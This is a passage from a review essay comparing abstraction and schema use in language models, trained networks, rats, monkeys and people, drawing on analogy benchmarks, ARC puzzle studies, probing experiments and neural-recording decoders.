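| In total | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that applying a relation is as hard for these models as finding it. People usually apply a relation easily once they have it, as Gick and Holyoak's readers did after the hint. The percentages probably overstate how well the second repair works, because the researchers report whichever combination of layers worked best. Some of the first repair's successes could also be luck, since any change of wording turns some wrong answers into right ones. Testing opening pairs from other failed analogies would provide a useful comparison. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and the replacement experiment covers only authors, composers and official languages.

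Stories are a harder test of structure. For each source story, Lee and colleagues gave the model an analogous story about different things and a distractor that shared many of the source's nouns. A linear probe on the middle layers of Qwen distinguished analogous pairs from distractor pairs with 83 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent.

They also measured how well the parts of two stories correspond. Two tokens count as a match if each is the other's most similar token in the opposite story. In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". The alignment score is

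M = (number of mutual matches) / (number of tokens in the shorter story)

When a model answered correctly, the source story aligned better with the analogous story than with the distractor. When it answered wrongly, the distractor aligned better in most layers. Shared nouns should favour the distractor, which makes the result for correct answers more convincing. But M counts only matches between single tokens. Gentner's theory of analogy requires the relations to correspond as well, as when water flows through the house and air flows through the lungs. A model could match all four nouns without representing the flow. Lee and colleagues did not change the alignment to test whether the answers changed too, so alignment might accompany a correct answer without causing it.

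### When analogy appears in training

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on a task much like Hinton's two families. The task has two groups of entities with the same relations inside each, so every member of one group has a counterpart in the other, just as Alfonso is Colin's counterpart in Hinton's task. A special symbol marks a request for the counterpart. The network is trained on the relations within each group and most of the counterpart pairs, then tested on pairs it never saw. To answer correctly, it must use the fact that the two entities occupy the same place in their groups.

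The networks first learned the training facts, then how to combine two known relations, and only later how to find new counterparts. This last ability was fragile: it never appeared with only 100 kinds of relation, because the entities were then too hard to tell apart, and in some settings the networks learned it and then lost it. A little weight decay made it appear sooner, as in grokking, but strong weight decay prevented it, though the networks could still combine relations. Medium-width networks learned it more readily than narrower or wider ones. Deeper networks seemed to do worse until Minegishi and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, so some of the apparent effects of size may come from the training settings. The default task has ten entities per group and holds back a tenth of the counterparts, which is a single fact by the paper's definitions. The results average only three runs.

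Minegishi and colleagues explain the ability by a fixed step, as in word arithmetic. Attention brings the entity's vector to the position of the special symbol, and the network adds the symbol's own vector f:

counterpart ≈ entity + f

For this to work, the two groups must form the same shape in the network's vector space. The Dirichlet energy, here the sum of squared distances between counterparts, fell before the network could name new counterparts. It measures the match in shape only indirectly, because counterparts could be close together but separated by steps in random directions, or far apart but separated by parallel steps. The cosine similarity between f and the step from entity to counterpart is a more direct measure, and it rose together with accuracy.

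Minegishi and colleagues then gave Gemma 2 models a similar puzzle in the prompt. The energy fell in the later layers as the right answer became more probable. This does not show that Gemma adds a vector, and they say much of their evidence is correlational.

The two studies find the difficulty in different places, partly because they set different problems. Minegishi and colleagues give the network a symbol that names the mapping, so it never has to work out which relation the analogy is about. Many of the failures in Lee and colleagues' study began there. The alignment also peaked in the middle layers in one study and grew towards the end in the other, although the measures, models and tasks all differ. A fixed step cannot fully explain how language models handle analogies, since function vectors for antonyms work in both directions.

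### Whether to call them symbols

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were poor models of the mind because thought is systematic. Someone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Systems that combine symbols by rules have this property automatically, but the networks of the time did not.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, reply that the argument is no longer convincing. When judged by the same standards, networks now combine familiar elements in new ways about as well as people do. About 67 percent of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that did not appear in its training data. Networks still make mistakes, such as attaching a property to the wrong object in a picture, but people aren't perfectly systematic either. If networks can combine elements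 this well without built-in symbols, people's ability to do so is no longer good evidence that the mind contains symbols.

Griffiths and colleagues still see a role for symbols. They follow the neuroscientist David Marr in distinguishing the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses. Language, logic and computer code are symbolic systems, and they produced most of the data on which language models train, so symbols describe the problem these models solve. The neural network describes the procedure, including behaviour that no neat set of rules would predict.

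Webb and McCoy both co-wrote that article, but their experimental papers go further and argue that the procedure also contains something like symbols. Yang and colleagues, whose senior author is Webb, think both sides are partly right. The mechanism emerged from training, which counts against the claim that it must be innate, but it resembles the symbol processing that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought necessary. Li and Webb's finding that varied data can produce such mechanisms even in a network without attention supports the first point.

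McCoy and colleagues hold a view that Smolensky called limitivism, that networks approach symbol systems but never quite become them. Their best evidence comes from GPT-OSS, where they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from the activation at the final full stop. At the middle layer, the decoder got 71 percent of the sentences exactly right from the activation itself and 96 percent from the equation's approximation of it. They infer that the activation contains a noisy version of a symbolic structure and that the equation removes the noise. They acknowledge that this noise could also be information the model uses for something else.

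The opposing view, which McCoy and colleagues trace to Rumelhart, McClelland and others, is that symbolic descriptions are "occasionally useful but often misleading". Several findings give this view some support. Symbol abstraction heads retain traces of the word, function vectors change with the prompt's format, and in long lists models shift from using tags to retrieving items by particular words. A variable in a computer program, by contrast, works the same way whatever its value.

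Limitivism currently fits the results best, but it is also the easiest position to fit, because it is consistent with nearly any success rate between chance and 100 percent. The pattern of errors would be more informative than the rate. If edits to a role fail at random, "a noisy symbol" is a fair description. If they fail mainly for unusual names or unfamiliar subjects, the model has something more like a set of similar procedures, each tied to its own kind of content.

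### Subjects, payers and missing waiters

Even an exact symbol for "subject" would not be enough to represent a role in a schema. The subject is Maria in "Maria paid Tom" and Tom in "Tom was paid by Maria", but Maria is the payer in both. A payment schema needs a role that stays with Maria when the sentence changes and through the rest of the story. McCoy and colleagues' successful edits to sentences, however, moved words between grammatical positions. Across the seven language models whose representations of full stops they studied, roles based on word order fitted complex sentences better than roles based on grammar.

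The rule ABA is also a schema only in a minimal sense, since it has three positions and one relation, sameness. It has no default fillers, because no word is more likely than another to follow "sock leaf" until the examples establish the rule. It also doesn't restrict what can fill a role. The restaurant schema has both defaults and restrictions, which is why a reader can assume there was a waiter in a story that never mentions one.

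The stories that Lee and colleagues used come closest to this kind of knowledge, but the evidence from them consists of probes and similarities. The method of moving "polite" from one noun to another would be a stronger test if researchers applied it to events. They could change the payer from Maria to Tom early in a restaurant story and ask much later who has the receipt. They could repeat this with versions of the story that state who paid in the active voice, state it in the passive, or only imply it.

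## Behavioural tests of transfer to unfamiliar material

Outside researchers cannot edit the activations of most commercial models because they lack access to the internals, but they can still test the models' behaviour. The usual method is to keep the relations in a problem, change its surface details, and check whether the model still answers correctly. A model with a general schema for buying a meal should still identify who ends up with less money if the restaurant becomes a canteen on a space station and the customer pays in invented coins. If the model has learned only which words tend to occur together, its accuracy should fall.

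But performance can also fall because an unfamiliar surface makes a problem harder to read. Researchers therefore give the changed problems to people as well, and check that the model can process the new material. Success is also hard to interpret if the training data may have included similar problems.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

If "abcd" changes to "abce", what should "ijkl" change to? Most people answer "ijkm", because the last letter moved one step along the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed such puzzles as a simple setting for studying analogy.

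In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave analogy problems to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of problem, and the researchers concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy without training on the task. Hodel and West disagreed in *Response* (2023), reporting that GPT-3 failed simple variants of the problems that people still solved.

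Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on a larger scale. They shuffled 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and included the new alphabet in each problem. For example, if "e" and "m" trade places, the alphabet begins a b c d m f g h i j k l e n.

| Alphabet | Example | Question | Answer |
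|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | abcd → abce | ijkl → ? | ijkm |
| "e" and "m" swapped | abcd → abcm | ijkl → ? | ijke |

Both rows use the same relation, replacing the last letter with its successor. A model will answer "ijkm" in the second row if it reverts to the ordinary alphabet or just copies the new letter from the example.

On the simplest problems, people stayed accurate with the altered alphabets, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. The difference was smaller on harder problems, such as those that also reverse the order of the letters, because people and models both did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet. When Lewis and Mitchell asked the models directly for the letter before or after another in the altered alphabet, the models usually answered correctly.

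Some changes affected the models more than others. In puzzles made of rows and columns of digits, replacing the digits with symbols made little difference, but moving the blank from its usual place in the bottom right corner lowered the models' accuracy without lowering people's. In story analogies, the order of the answer options affected the models' choices but not people's.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the obstacle was counting. A model can recall the order of the ordinary alphabet, but in a shuffled one it has to work out each letter's position. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it still had to work out what to count, and it reached roughly human accuracy on the shuffled alphabets.

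The reply is persuasive about GPT-4 with code. Naming one successor is easier than locating several letters while also solving an analogy, so trouble with counting could still explain the models' errors even though they answered the direct questions correctly. But the original claim was about GPT-3 answering without help, and the altered alphabets did reduce its accuracy. The models in this dispute are also old, and Lewis and Mitchell did not let them reason step by step before answering, as current models routinely do.

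### Grid puzzles and the digits that stand for colours

The most prominent tests of newer models use the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and each pair shows a grid before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule, such as "remove the top and bottom objects", and apply it to a new grid. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that GPT-4 still did much worse than people on ConceptARC, a simpler set of such puzzles.

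Scores have risen sharply since then. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original corpus, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 percent in May 2025, while OpenAI itself reported 95.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On the interactive ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation measured 62.7 percent for Astra using the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. These scores are strong evidence that language models can infer new rules from a few examples. However, they count only correct solutions, so they don't show which rule the model used.

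One reason for caution is that models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The digits are arbitrary, so replacing every 1 with a question mark and every 3 with an @ sign leaves the puzzle unchanged. Beger, Yi and colleagues replaced all ten digits this way and tested GPT-5.2 twice on each public evaluation set (*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, 2025).

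| Puzzles | With digits | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, run 1 | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, run 2 | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, run 1 | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, run 2 | 23.5% | 13.5% |

As with the altered alphabets, changing the surface of the puzzles but not their rules lowered accuracy, this time in a much newer model that reasons before it answers. Beger and colleagues suspect that training on ARC puzzles has fitted models to the digits. Grids of punctuation marks might also be harder for a model to read, whatever the puzzle. A comprehension check like the one for shuffled alphabets could separate these explanations. Either way, GPT-5.2 solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols, so the digits account for only part of its success.

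### Right answers from unintended rules

In their main study, Beger and colleagues used the 480 ConceptARC puzzles, which cover 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for each puzzle's rule as well as the finished grid, then judged by hand whether the rule expressed the intended concept. With text input, o3 solved 77 percent of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73 percent that people solved from pictures.

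In one puzzle, colours are coded as numbers and the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. For the row 1, 2, 3, this correctly gives 2. If the colours had different codes and the row were 1, 5, 3, the answer would be 5, but Claude's rule would give 3. The rule fits the examples only because of how the colours happen to be numbered.

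When o3 could also use Python, about 27 percent of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was similar for Gemini, about 19 percent for Claude and about 7 percent for people. The human figure is less certain, because people gave no rule, or one too unclear to classify, for about 19 percent of their correct answers. People also saw pictures, so digits could not mislead them. Beger and colleagues concede that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they worked from text.

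A model may state a rule it did not use, but in over 90 percent of the cases the researchers checked, its grid followed from its stated rule. The rules were less stable than the scores. When each model attempted 48 puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54 to 56 percent of eligible cases. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of whether a model "has" the intended concept, since the same model may find the concept on one attempt and a shortcut on the next.

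With pictures, accuracy on the finished grids instead understated how often o3 found the intended rule. Even with Python, o3 produced the correct grid for only 29 percent of the puzzles, yet it stated the intended rule for 40 percent. Some of its failures came from errors in reading or drawing the grid, which a score based only on finished grids would count as failures of abstraction.

### Using the same rule repeatedly

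A person who understands a rule can usually do more with it than complete one example. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, therefore gave models five further tasks for each ARC puzzle:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new examples follow it
- make up a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

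Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63 to 89 percent of 400 public puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five further tasks on only 21 to 58 percent. They passed all five on 1 to 8 percent of 50 new puzzles.

Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passed each task 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59 percent of the time. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and nobody has measured how often people would pass all five, so we can't tell from the 1 to 8 percent pass rates how far models are from human understanding. The change in ranking is more informative. Kimi K2.5 solved fewer puzzles than MiniMax M2.5 in the ordinary way (63 against 73 percent) but passed all five tasks nearly twice as often.

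PotARCin also tests whether a model's answers agree with the programs it writes. On the public puzzles, when a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its answer agreed with its program only 21 percent of the time. Beger and colleagues conclude that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a low figure is almost inevitable, because a wrong answer must contradict a program that is right in every case. A better measure would be how often models get other tasks wrong after writing a correct program. Each task also began in a new conversation, so the model could not consult its program, and its results varied between attempts anyway. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both runs.

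*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) varied the example and kept the task the same. It generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three worked examples and ten test grids. The best of the open models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93 percent of the puzzles and all ten in 23 percent. A solver that had the rule and could apply it reliably would solve all ten. But the answer must match in every cell, so one slip in a large grid is scored the same as a wrong rule.

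The models did best on positions in the grid and worst on comparing and counting. Qwen3.5-27B scored 83 percent on "center" but 40 percent on "order" and 36 percent on "same or different". "Same or different" is also the relation behind the ABA rule, which Llama 3 70B completed well with words. This suggests that a model can handle a relation between tokens but struggle with it between shapes spread over many tokens.

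VARC, a small network that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch, solved every test grid in 2 percent of the puzzles when trained on three examples per puzzle, and in 58 percent when trained on 24. The second figure is higher than that of any of the large models, but the comparison is not quite fair, since VARC trained on examples of these puzzles and the large models were given only three in the prompt. VARC's improvement with more examples fits Li and Webb's finding that varied data make shortcuts less useful.

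### From orbits to forces

Another way to find out what a model has learned is to teach it something new and see how it generalises. Vafa and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), call this an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several. For example, someone who sees one white swan and guesses that all swans are white reveals a belief that all swans have the same colour.

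Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets, which it did very accurately. In Newtonian mechanics, a single law explains all such paths:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The force F depends on the two masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r between them, and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The researchers then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small set of examples to output the force at each point of a path. A model that already relied on something like Newton's law should need few examples to extend it to new cases.

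The model did not generalise in this way. Vafa and colleagues looked for the law behind its force predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The resulting formula made no physical sense. They also applied the method to the board game Othello and to lattice problems, where the true rules are known.

Planetary orbits can be predicted accurately without the most general law. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler described them as ellipses, without any force to explain them. A network that learned the shapes of orbits could predict a planet's next position as well as one that learned the force law, so training would not reward it for finding that law. It would have compressed its data, but the result would not help it predict the path of a rocket that fires its engine halfway through its flight. Failing a test on forces is therefore evidence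 against one particular abstraction, and the model may have formed another that the researchers did not test.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) accepts the negative result and adds that forces did not appear inside a transformer the size of GPT-2 even after training on 20 billion tokens. It treats the cause as an open question, and its title suggests that inductive biases guide a transformer from a Keplerian model to a Newtonian one.

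### Remembering what fits and what doesn't

Schemas also affect memory, as when Bartlett's readers remembered a seal hunt as a fishing trip. Samiei and colleagues argue that language models show the same effects, and distinguish three cases by how well new information fits what the model has learned. If it fits well, the model can use it from the prompt without changing its weights. They compare this to integration, in which a person quickly adds a fact to an existing schema. If it fits partly, the model may keep only the parts that match its training or invent details that match better, which they compare to assimilation. If it conflicts, prompting fails and the model needs further training, which can overwrite older knowledge. They compare this to accommodation.

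The comparison is suggestive, but it confuses how well information fits what the model already knows with how the model receives it. Information in a prompt disappears when the conversation ends, as Samiei and colleagues acknowledge, whereas people store the information they integrate. And developers decide whether to put a fact in the prompt or fine-tune the model on it. To show that fit makes the difference, researchers would have to present fitting and conflicting facts in the same way.

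Conflicting information can also take effect without retraining, at least when a prompt repeats it and the question follows at once. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiment, GPT-J rarely gave the right answer after a prompt had twice stated a false one. Samiei and colleagues rely on other researchers' findings and report no experiment of their own, so their three cases are best read as predictions.

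Human memory experiments suggest a way to test whether neural networks form schemas. Researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on short restaurant stories that differ only in how well they fit the usual pattern. In one, the customer pays after the meal, in another before it, and in a third the waiter pays the customer. They could then ask the model to recall each story without seeing it again, and measure how much training it needed to do so. What the model gets wrong matters as much as how often it makes mistakes. People tend to recall events in the usual order even when a story changed it, so a model with a similar schema should misremember the customer who paid before the meal as paying after it.

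Samiei and colleagues note that people sometimes remember highly unusual information better than information that fits a schema slightly. A model whose recall only worsened as the fit worsened would differ from people in this respect, even if it also made Bartlett's kind of error. Neither this result nor a human-like one would show whether the model had abstracted a pattern or was drawing on many similar stories, unless the test stories also put new people and things in the familiar roles.

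### What answers leave open

More test cases can rule out a particular shortcut, such as Claude's rule for the middle colour, but any finite set of answers is compatible with several rules. Answers are also weak evidence of how a network reaches them. Some of Li and Webb's networks solved new prompts almost perfectly without forming an abstract role that transferred between words, and Kumar and colleagues found very different internal representations in networks that produce nearly the same image of a skull.

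Mondorf and colleagues therefore also examined Qwen3.5-27B's activations at the end of the worked examples. They measured how often a puzzle's activations were closer to those of a puzzle that required the same kind of action, such as recolouring or removing objects, than to those of a puzzle that required a different action. Chance would give 50 percent. The figure peaked at 73 percent in an intermediate layer, and was still 72 percent there when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. Grouping by concept, such as "inside and outside", was weaker, at 65 percent. The model seems to organise puzzles more by the action they require than by the concept their designers had in mind.

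The researchers have not shown that the model uses this organisation to solve the puzzles. They suggest testing this by moving the activations for one puzzle towards a different group. If the model then removed the objects inside a box instead of recolouring them, and still left those outside alone, this would show that it represents the action separately from the objects it acts on.

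## Schemas in animal and human brains compared with networks

Samiei and colleagues predicted that a language model absorbs new information more easily when it fits what the model has already learned. Neuroscientists had tested the same idea in rats in 2007 and traced where in the brain the new memories ended up.

### New places in a familiar arena

In *Schemas and memory consolidation* (2007), Tse, Langston and colleagues taught rats where to find six flavours of food in an arena 1.6 metres square. At the start of each trial, a rat tasted one flavour, such as banana, in a box at the edge. It then had to find the one sand-filled well that held more of that flavour. The rats had one trial per flavour in each session and took about a month to build a reliable map of the six pairs of flavour and location. When the researchers left out the taste at the start, performance fell to chance, so the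 rats were not simply smelling the buried food.

The researchers then replaced two of the wells with new ones nearby, each paired with a new flavour. After one rewarded trial with each new flavour, the rats remembered the correct well a day later.

Two days after that single trial, the researchers destroyed about 90 percent of the hippocampus, which forms new memories, in ten of the 18 rats. The ten rats still remembered both the old pairs and the new ones, although the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, was usually thought to need weeks to store memories without the hippocampus. These rats could not learn any further pairs, so they are unlikely to have relearned the new ones after the operation. In another group, the same damage three hours after the trial erased the new memories.

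When the rats moved to a second arena with new flavours and landmarks, even the undamaged rats learned as slowly as they had the first time. This suggests that they had not just become better at this type of task.

Another experiment tested whether rats need a consistent layout or only familiarity. Nine rats trained over the same period in two arenas, each with six flavours and six wells. In one arena each flavour was always paired with the same well, while in the other the researchers changed the pairs after every two sessions. The rats then had one trial with each of two new pairs in each arena, and a day later they remembered only those from the consistent arena. They took about 20 seconds to reach the right well in both arenas, so a difference in motivation is an unlikely explanation. However, the rats may have learned that pairs in the changing arena don't last, and so paid less attention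 to new ones there.

A restaurant schema lets people infer that a diner paid, but knowing where banana and bacon are doesn't tell a rat where a new flavour will be. Knowing the layout did help the rats store new facts. People also remember material better when it fits what they know, and *Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory* lists examples ranging from pairs of faces and houses to film clips.

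### Why a trout is easier to learn than a penguin

The rat findings posed a problem for complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland and two colleagues had proposed in 1995. The theory holds that the hippocampus learns quickly and the neocortex slowly, because fast changes to the neocortex's connections would damage what it already stores. In *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, McClelland (2013) returned to the network he had used to support the theory and trained it on new facts consistent with what it had already learned.

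The network receives an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and has to produce "grow, move, fly, sing". McClelland trained it on eight plants and animals, then taught it what kind of thing a new animal is and what it can do. The network quickly learned that a trout is a fish that swims and that a cardinal is a bird that flies, with little effect on what it had learned about other animals. Learning that a penguin is a bird that swims took many more presentations and interfered with that earlier learning. Mixing the old examples back into training reduced the interference but slowed the new learning.

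The learning rate was the same each time, so the difference had to come from the direction of the weight changes. McClelland compared how far the weights ended up from where they started with how far they travelled on the way:

efficiency = (total net change) / (sum of the changes at every step)

A weight's efficiency is its net change divided by the total size of its changes. A weight that rises by 0.1 five times has an efficiency of 0.5/0.5 = 1. If it rises by 0.1 three times and falls by 0.1 twice, its efficiency is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. For the weights that place an item in the network's internal representation, efficiency was 0.93 when the new animal was a trout or a cardinal, and 0.27 for impossible creatures, such as one that was both a plant and a fish and could sing. Every fact about the trout moves its representation towards those of the other fish, whereas the two facts about the penguin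 move its representation in different directions.

In a further test, McClelland froze every weight except those from the new animal's own input unit. The network still learned the trout and the cardinal within 20 passes, in the sense that every output was closer to right than wrong, but it failed to learn the penguin even after 100 passes. The network can therefore learn an animal consistent with what it already knows just by placing it in the existing representation, which is a simple form of what Piaget called assimilation.

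The simulation also fits a later experiment, in which genes linked to changes in neural connections were more active in rats that learned two new pairs in a familiar arena than in rats exposed to six in an unfamiliar one. But learning about the trout was easier than the rats' task. The trout shares both its facts with the salmon, so the network could represent it the same way, while the rats had to learn wells they had never used. The design also protects old knowledge, because each item has its own input unit and changing that unit's weights cannot affect other items.

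### Decoders that work in new conditions

Detailed memories can also speed up learning, so recordings from neurons allow a more direct test of abstraction than learning speed does. Researchers train a linear decoder (neuroscientists' term for a linear probe) on recordings from some conditions and test it on recordings from others.

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four familiar images and had to release a button or keep holding it. A correct response earned a drink for two of the images and only avoided a delay for the other two. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images switched without warning from one set to another. The monkeys usually got the first image after a switch wrong, but then did better than chance on images they had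 not yet seen since the switch. They had evidently inferred which set of rules, or context, applied.

A made-up example with two neurons shows why a decoder may find the context in every condition and still fail to transfer:

| Condition | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Context 1, rewarded | 1 | 1 |
| Context 2, rewarded | 3 | 1 |
| Context 1, unrewarded | 5 | 8 |
| Context 2, unrewarded | 5 | 4 |

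A decoder trained on all four rows can subtract neuron 1 from neuron 2. This gives 0 and 3 for context 1, and −2 and −1 for context 2, so a cut-off at −0.5 separates the contexts. A decoder trained only on the rewarded rows will use neuron 1, with a cut-off at 2. It then assigns both unrewarded rows to context 2 and gets one of them wrong. If the unrewarded rows were (1, 5) and (3, 5) instead, the same cut-off would classify both correctly.

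The steps from context 1 to context 2 are perpendicular in the table and parallel in the second version, so their abstraction scores are 0 and 1. Yang, Saxe and Latham derived an approximate formula for the transferred decoder's error rate:

error ≈ Φ( −αd / 2σ )

Here α is the abstraction score, d is the distance between the two contexts in the test condition, σ is the spread of the activity along the decoder's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d is four times σ, the error is about 2 percent when α is 1, 16 percent when α is 0.5, and 50 percent (chance) when α is 0.

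Bernardi and colleagues studied the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex. Just before each image appeared, decoders for context and for whether the previous trial was rewarded transferred in all three areas. Soon after the image appeared, an ordinary decoder could still read the context from one prefrontal area with about 90 percent accuracy, but the transferred decoder fell to chance. That area therefore still carried information about the context, but no longer in an abstract format.

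The neurons also kept a lot of detail. There are 35 ways to divide the task's eight combinations of image and context into two groups of four. On average across these divisions, ordinary decoders identified the correct group 70 to 75 percent of the time before the image appeared and about 88 percent afterwards. These figures would have been lower if the neurons had encoded only context, reward and action, each along its own direction.

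When the monkeys made errors, the accuracy of the transferred context decoder fell by about 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and 7 in each prefrontal area. Bernardi and colleagues contrast this with ordinary decoding, whose accuracy did not fall significantly. But the estimated drops for ordinary decoding were 7, 6 and 5 points, with much wider margins of error, so the results do not clearly show that errors depend on the abstract format rather than on how well the neurons encode context in any format.

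Learning can produce this format. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, one pair of colours signalled the two contexts in one set of stimuli, and a different pair signalled them in a second set. Early in training, how strongly a neuron distinguished the contexts in one set did not correlate significantly with how strongly it did so in the other (r = −0.15). By the end of training, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one set worked on the other.

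Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons*, found a similar change in neurosurgical patients with electrodes in their brains. The patients learned whether to press left or right for each of four images, and a change in a hidden context reversed all the correct answers. Of the areas recorded, only the hippocampus encoded several features of the task in an abstract format, and it did so only once patients could infer the new answers after a reversal. The representations had similar geometry in patients who learned to do this by trial and error and in those who needed verbal instructions. A network trained by gradient descent on examples resembles the trial-and-error group much more than the instructed group.

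A hidden context is a single variable, but a schema also has positions. *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* comes closer to showing that the brain represents positions. People learned two sets of objects linked in the same pattern, so a ring in one set could have the same position as a bed in the other. Brain scans showed that the medial prefrontal cortex's response to an object depended on how far its position was from that of the preceding object, even when the two belonged to different sets. This is evidence that the region represents positions separately from the objects in them, but a scan averages over many neurons and cannot show how they do it.

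### The same geometry in trained networks

To compare their recordings with a network, Bernardi and colleagues trained one with two hidden layers of 100 units to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as above 4 or not. There are again 35 ways to divide the eight digits into equal groups. An ordinary decoder could learn all of them from the last hidden layer with close to 100 percent accuracy, but only the two divisions the network had been trained on transferred to new digits. Like the monkeys' neurons, the network represented these two divisions abstractly while keeping enough detail to separate the digits in other ways.

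The resemblance is less surprising because training labelled every image as odd or even and as large or small, whereas nobody labelled the context for the monkeys. Bernardi and colleagues also trained networks by reward on a simulated version of the monkeys' task, which is a fairer comparison because the context was hidden. These networks developed the main features of the monkeys' geometry in a considerable fraction of runs, but less consistently than the networks trained with labels.

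Yang, Saxe and Latham proved that abstraction improves with depth in simple linear networks, whose units pass on their summed input unchanged, then reported that it also increases along the macaque's ventral stream, the series of visual areas involved in recognising objects. This shared trend is a weak test, since under many accounts of vision later areas should depend less on incidental features of an image. It also concerns visual properties rather than which object does what to another.

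### Reusing a structure for new problems

In 2023 Vishwa Goudar and colleagues asked whether a network could reuse such structure to learn faster, as the rats had. They trained recurrent networks on a long series of problems, each of which required matching new pictures with responses. The networks learned later problems much faster than early ones. Activity during different problems followed similar paths within a subspace, a small set of directions in activation space. Reusing these paths reduced how much the weights had to change. McClelland's network learned the trout in much the same way, by connecting a new input to a representation it already had. Because the pictures were new in each problem, Goudar's result is better evidence about how networks handle new fillers than a decoder's transfer between familiar conditions.

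Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding*, built the division between structure and content into their model. They simulated a task for rodents in which an animal has to visit four places in a fixed order, A, B, C, D and back to A, to get rewards. The places change from one block of trials to the next, but the order stays the same. One part of the model learns the cycle of abstract goals. Another part, the grounding likelihood, learns

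P(location | goal)

the probability that each goal is at each location. If A moves from the upper left to the upper centre, only this second part has to change. The model outperformed versions without a schema, including some that trained on more data. One such version, trained on two blocks, learned a separate cycle for each.

In a harder variant the order is A, B, C, B, so B fills two positions. From B, the agent must go to C if it came from A, and to A if it came from C. Van de Maele and colleagues solved this by giving the model two possible internal states for the same location, much as a reader needs to distinguish Maria the payer from Maria the payee.

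Some of the model's units resemble cells in the rodent frontal cortex that track progress towards the next goal wherever that goal is, so the model is a plausible account of what such cells are for. But Van de Maele and colleagues built the separation of roles from fillers into the model, and it already represented the maze's layout before the task began. It is therefore not evidence that ordinary training would produce the separation.

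### Similar geometry, different computations

*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* argues that representational geometry can distinguish whether an animal solves a task by memorising every answer or by exploiting the structure of the stimuli, even when both strategies work equally well. It is much less safe to infer that two systems perform the same computation because their representations have the same geometry.

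In the monkeys' task, for example, one network could detect a change of context from an unexpected outcome, while another could count trials and switch context after about 60. The second would be less accurate around the switches, but both could represent context along one direction that is the same for every image and reward, so a decoder would transfer equally well in either. Changing the rules after 20 trials would distinguish them, because the counting network would keep applying the old rules.

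The test conditions in these experiments were also less new than those the rats faced. Bernardi and colleagues held some conditions back from the decoder, but the monkeys had practised all of them many times. The decoder's transfer to those conditions shows that the neurons encode familiar conditions in a regular way. McCoy and colleagues found the same kind of regularity in a language model when they left out combinations while fitting their equation to it.

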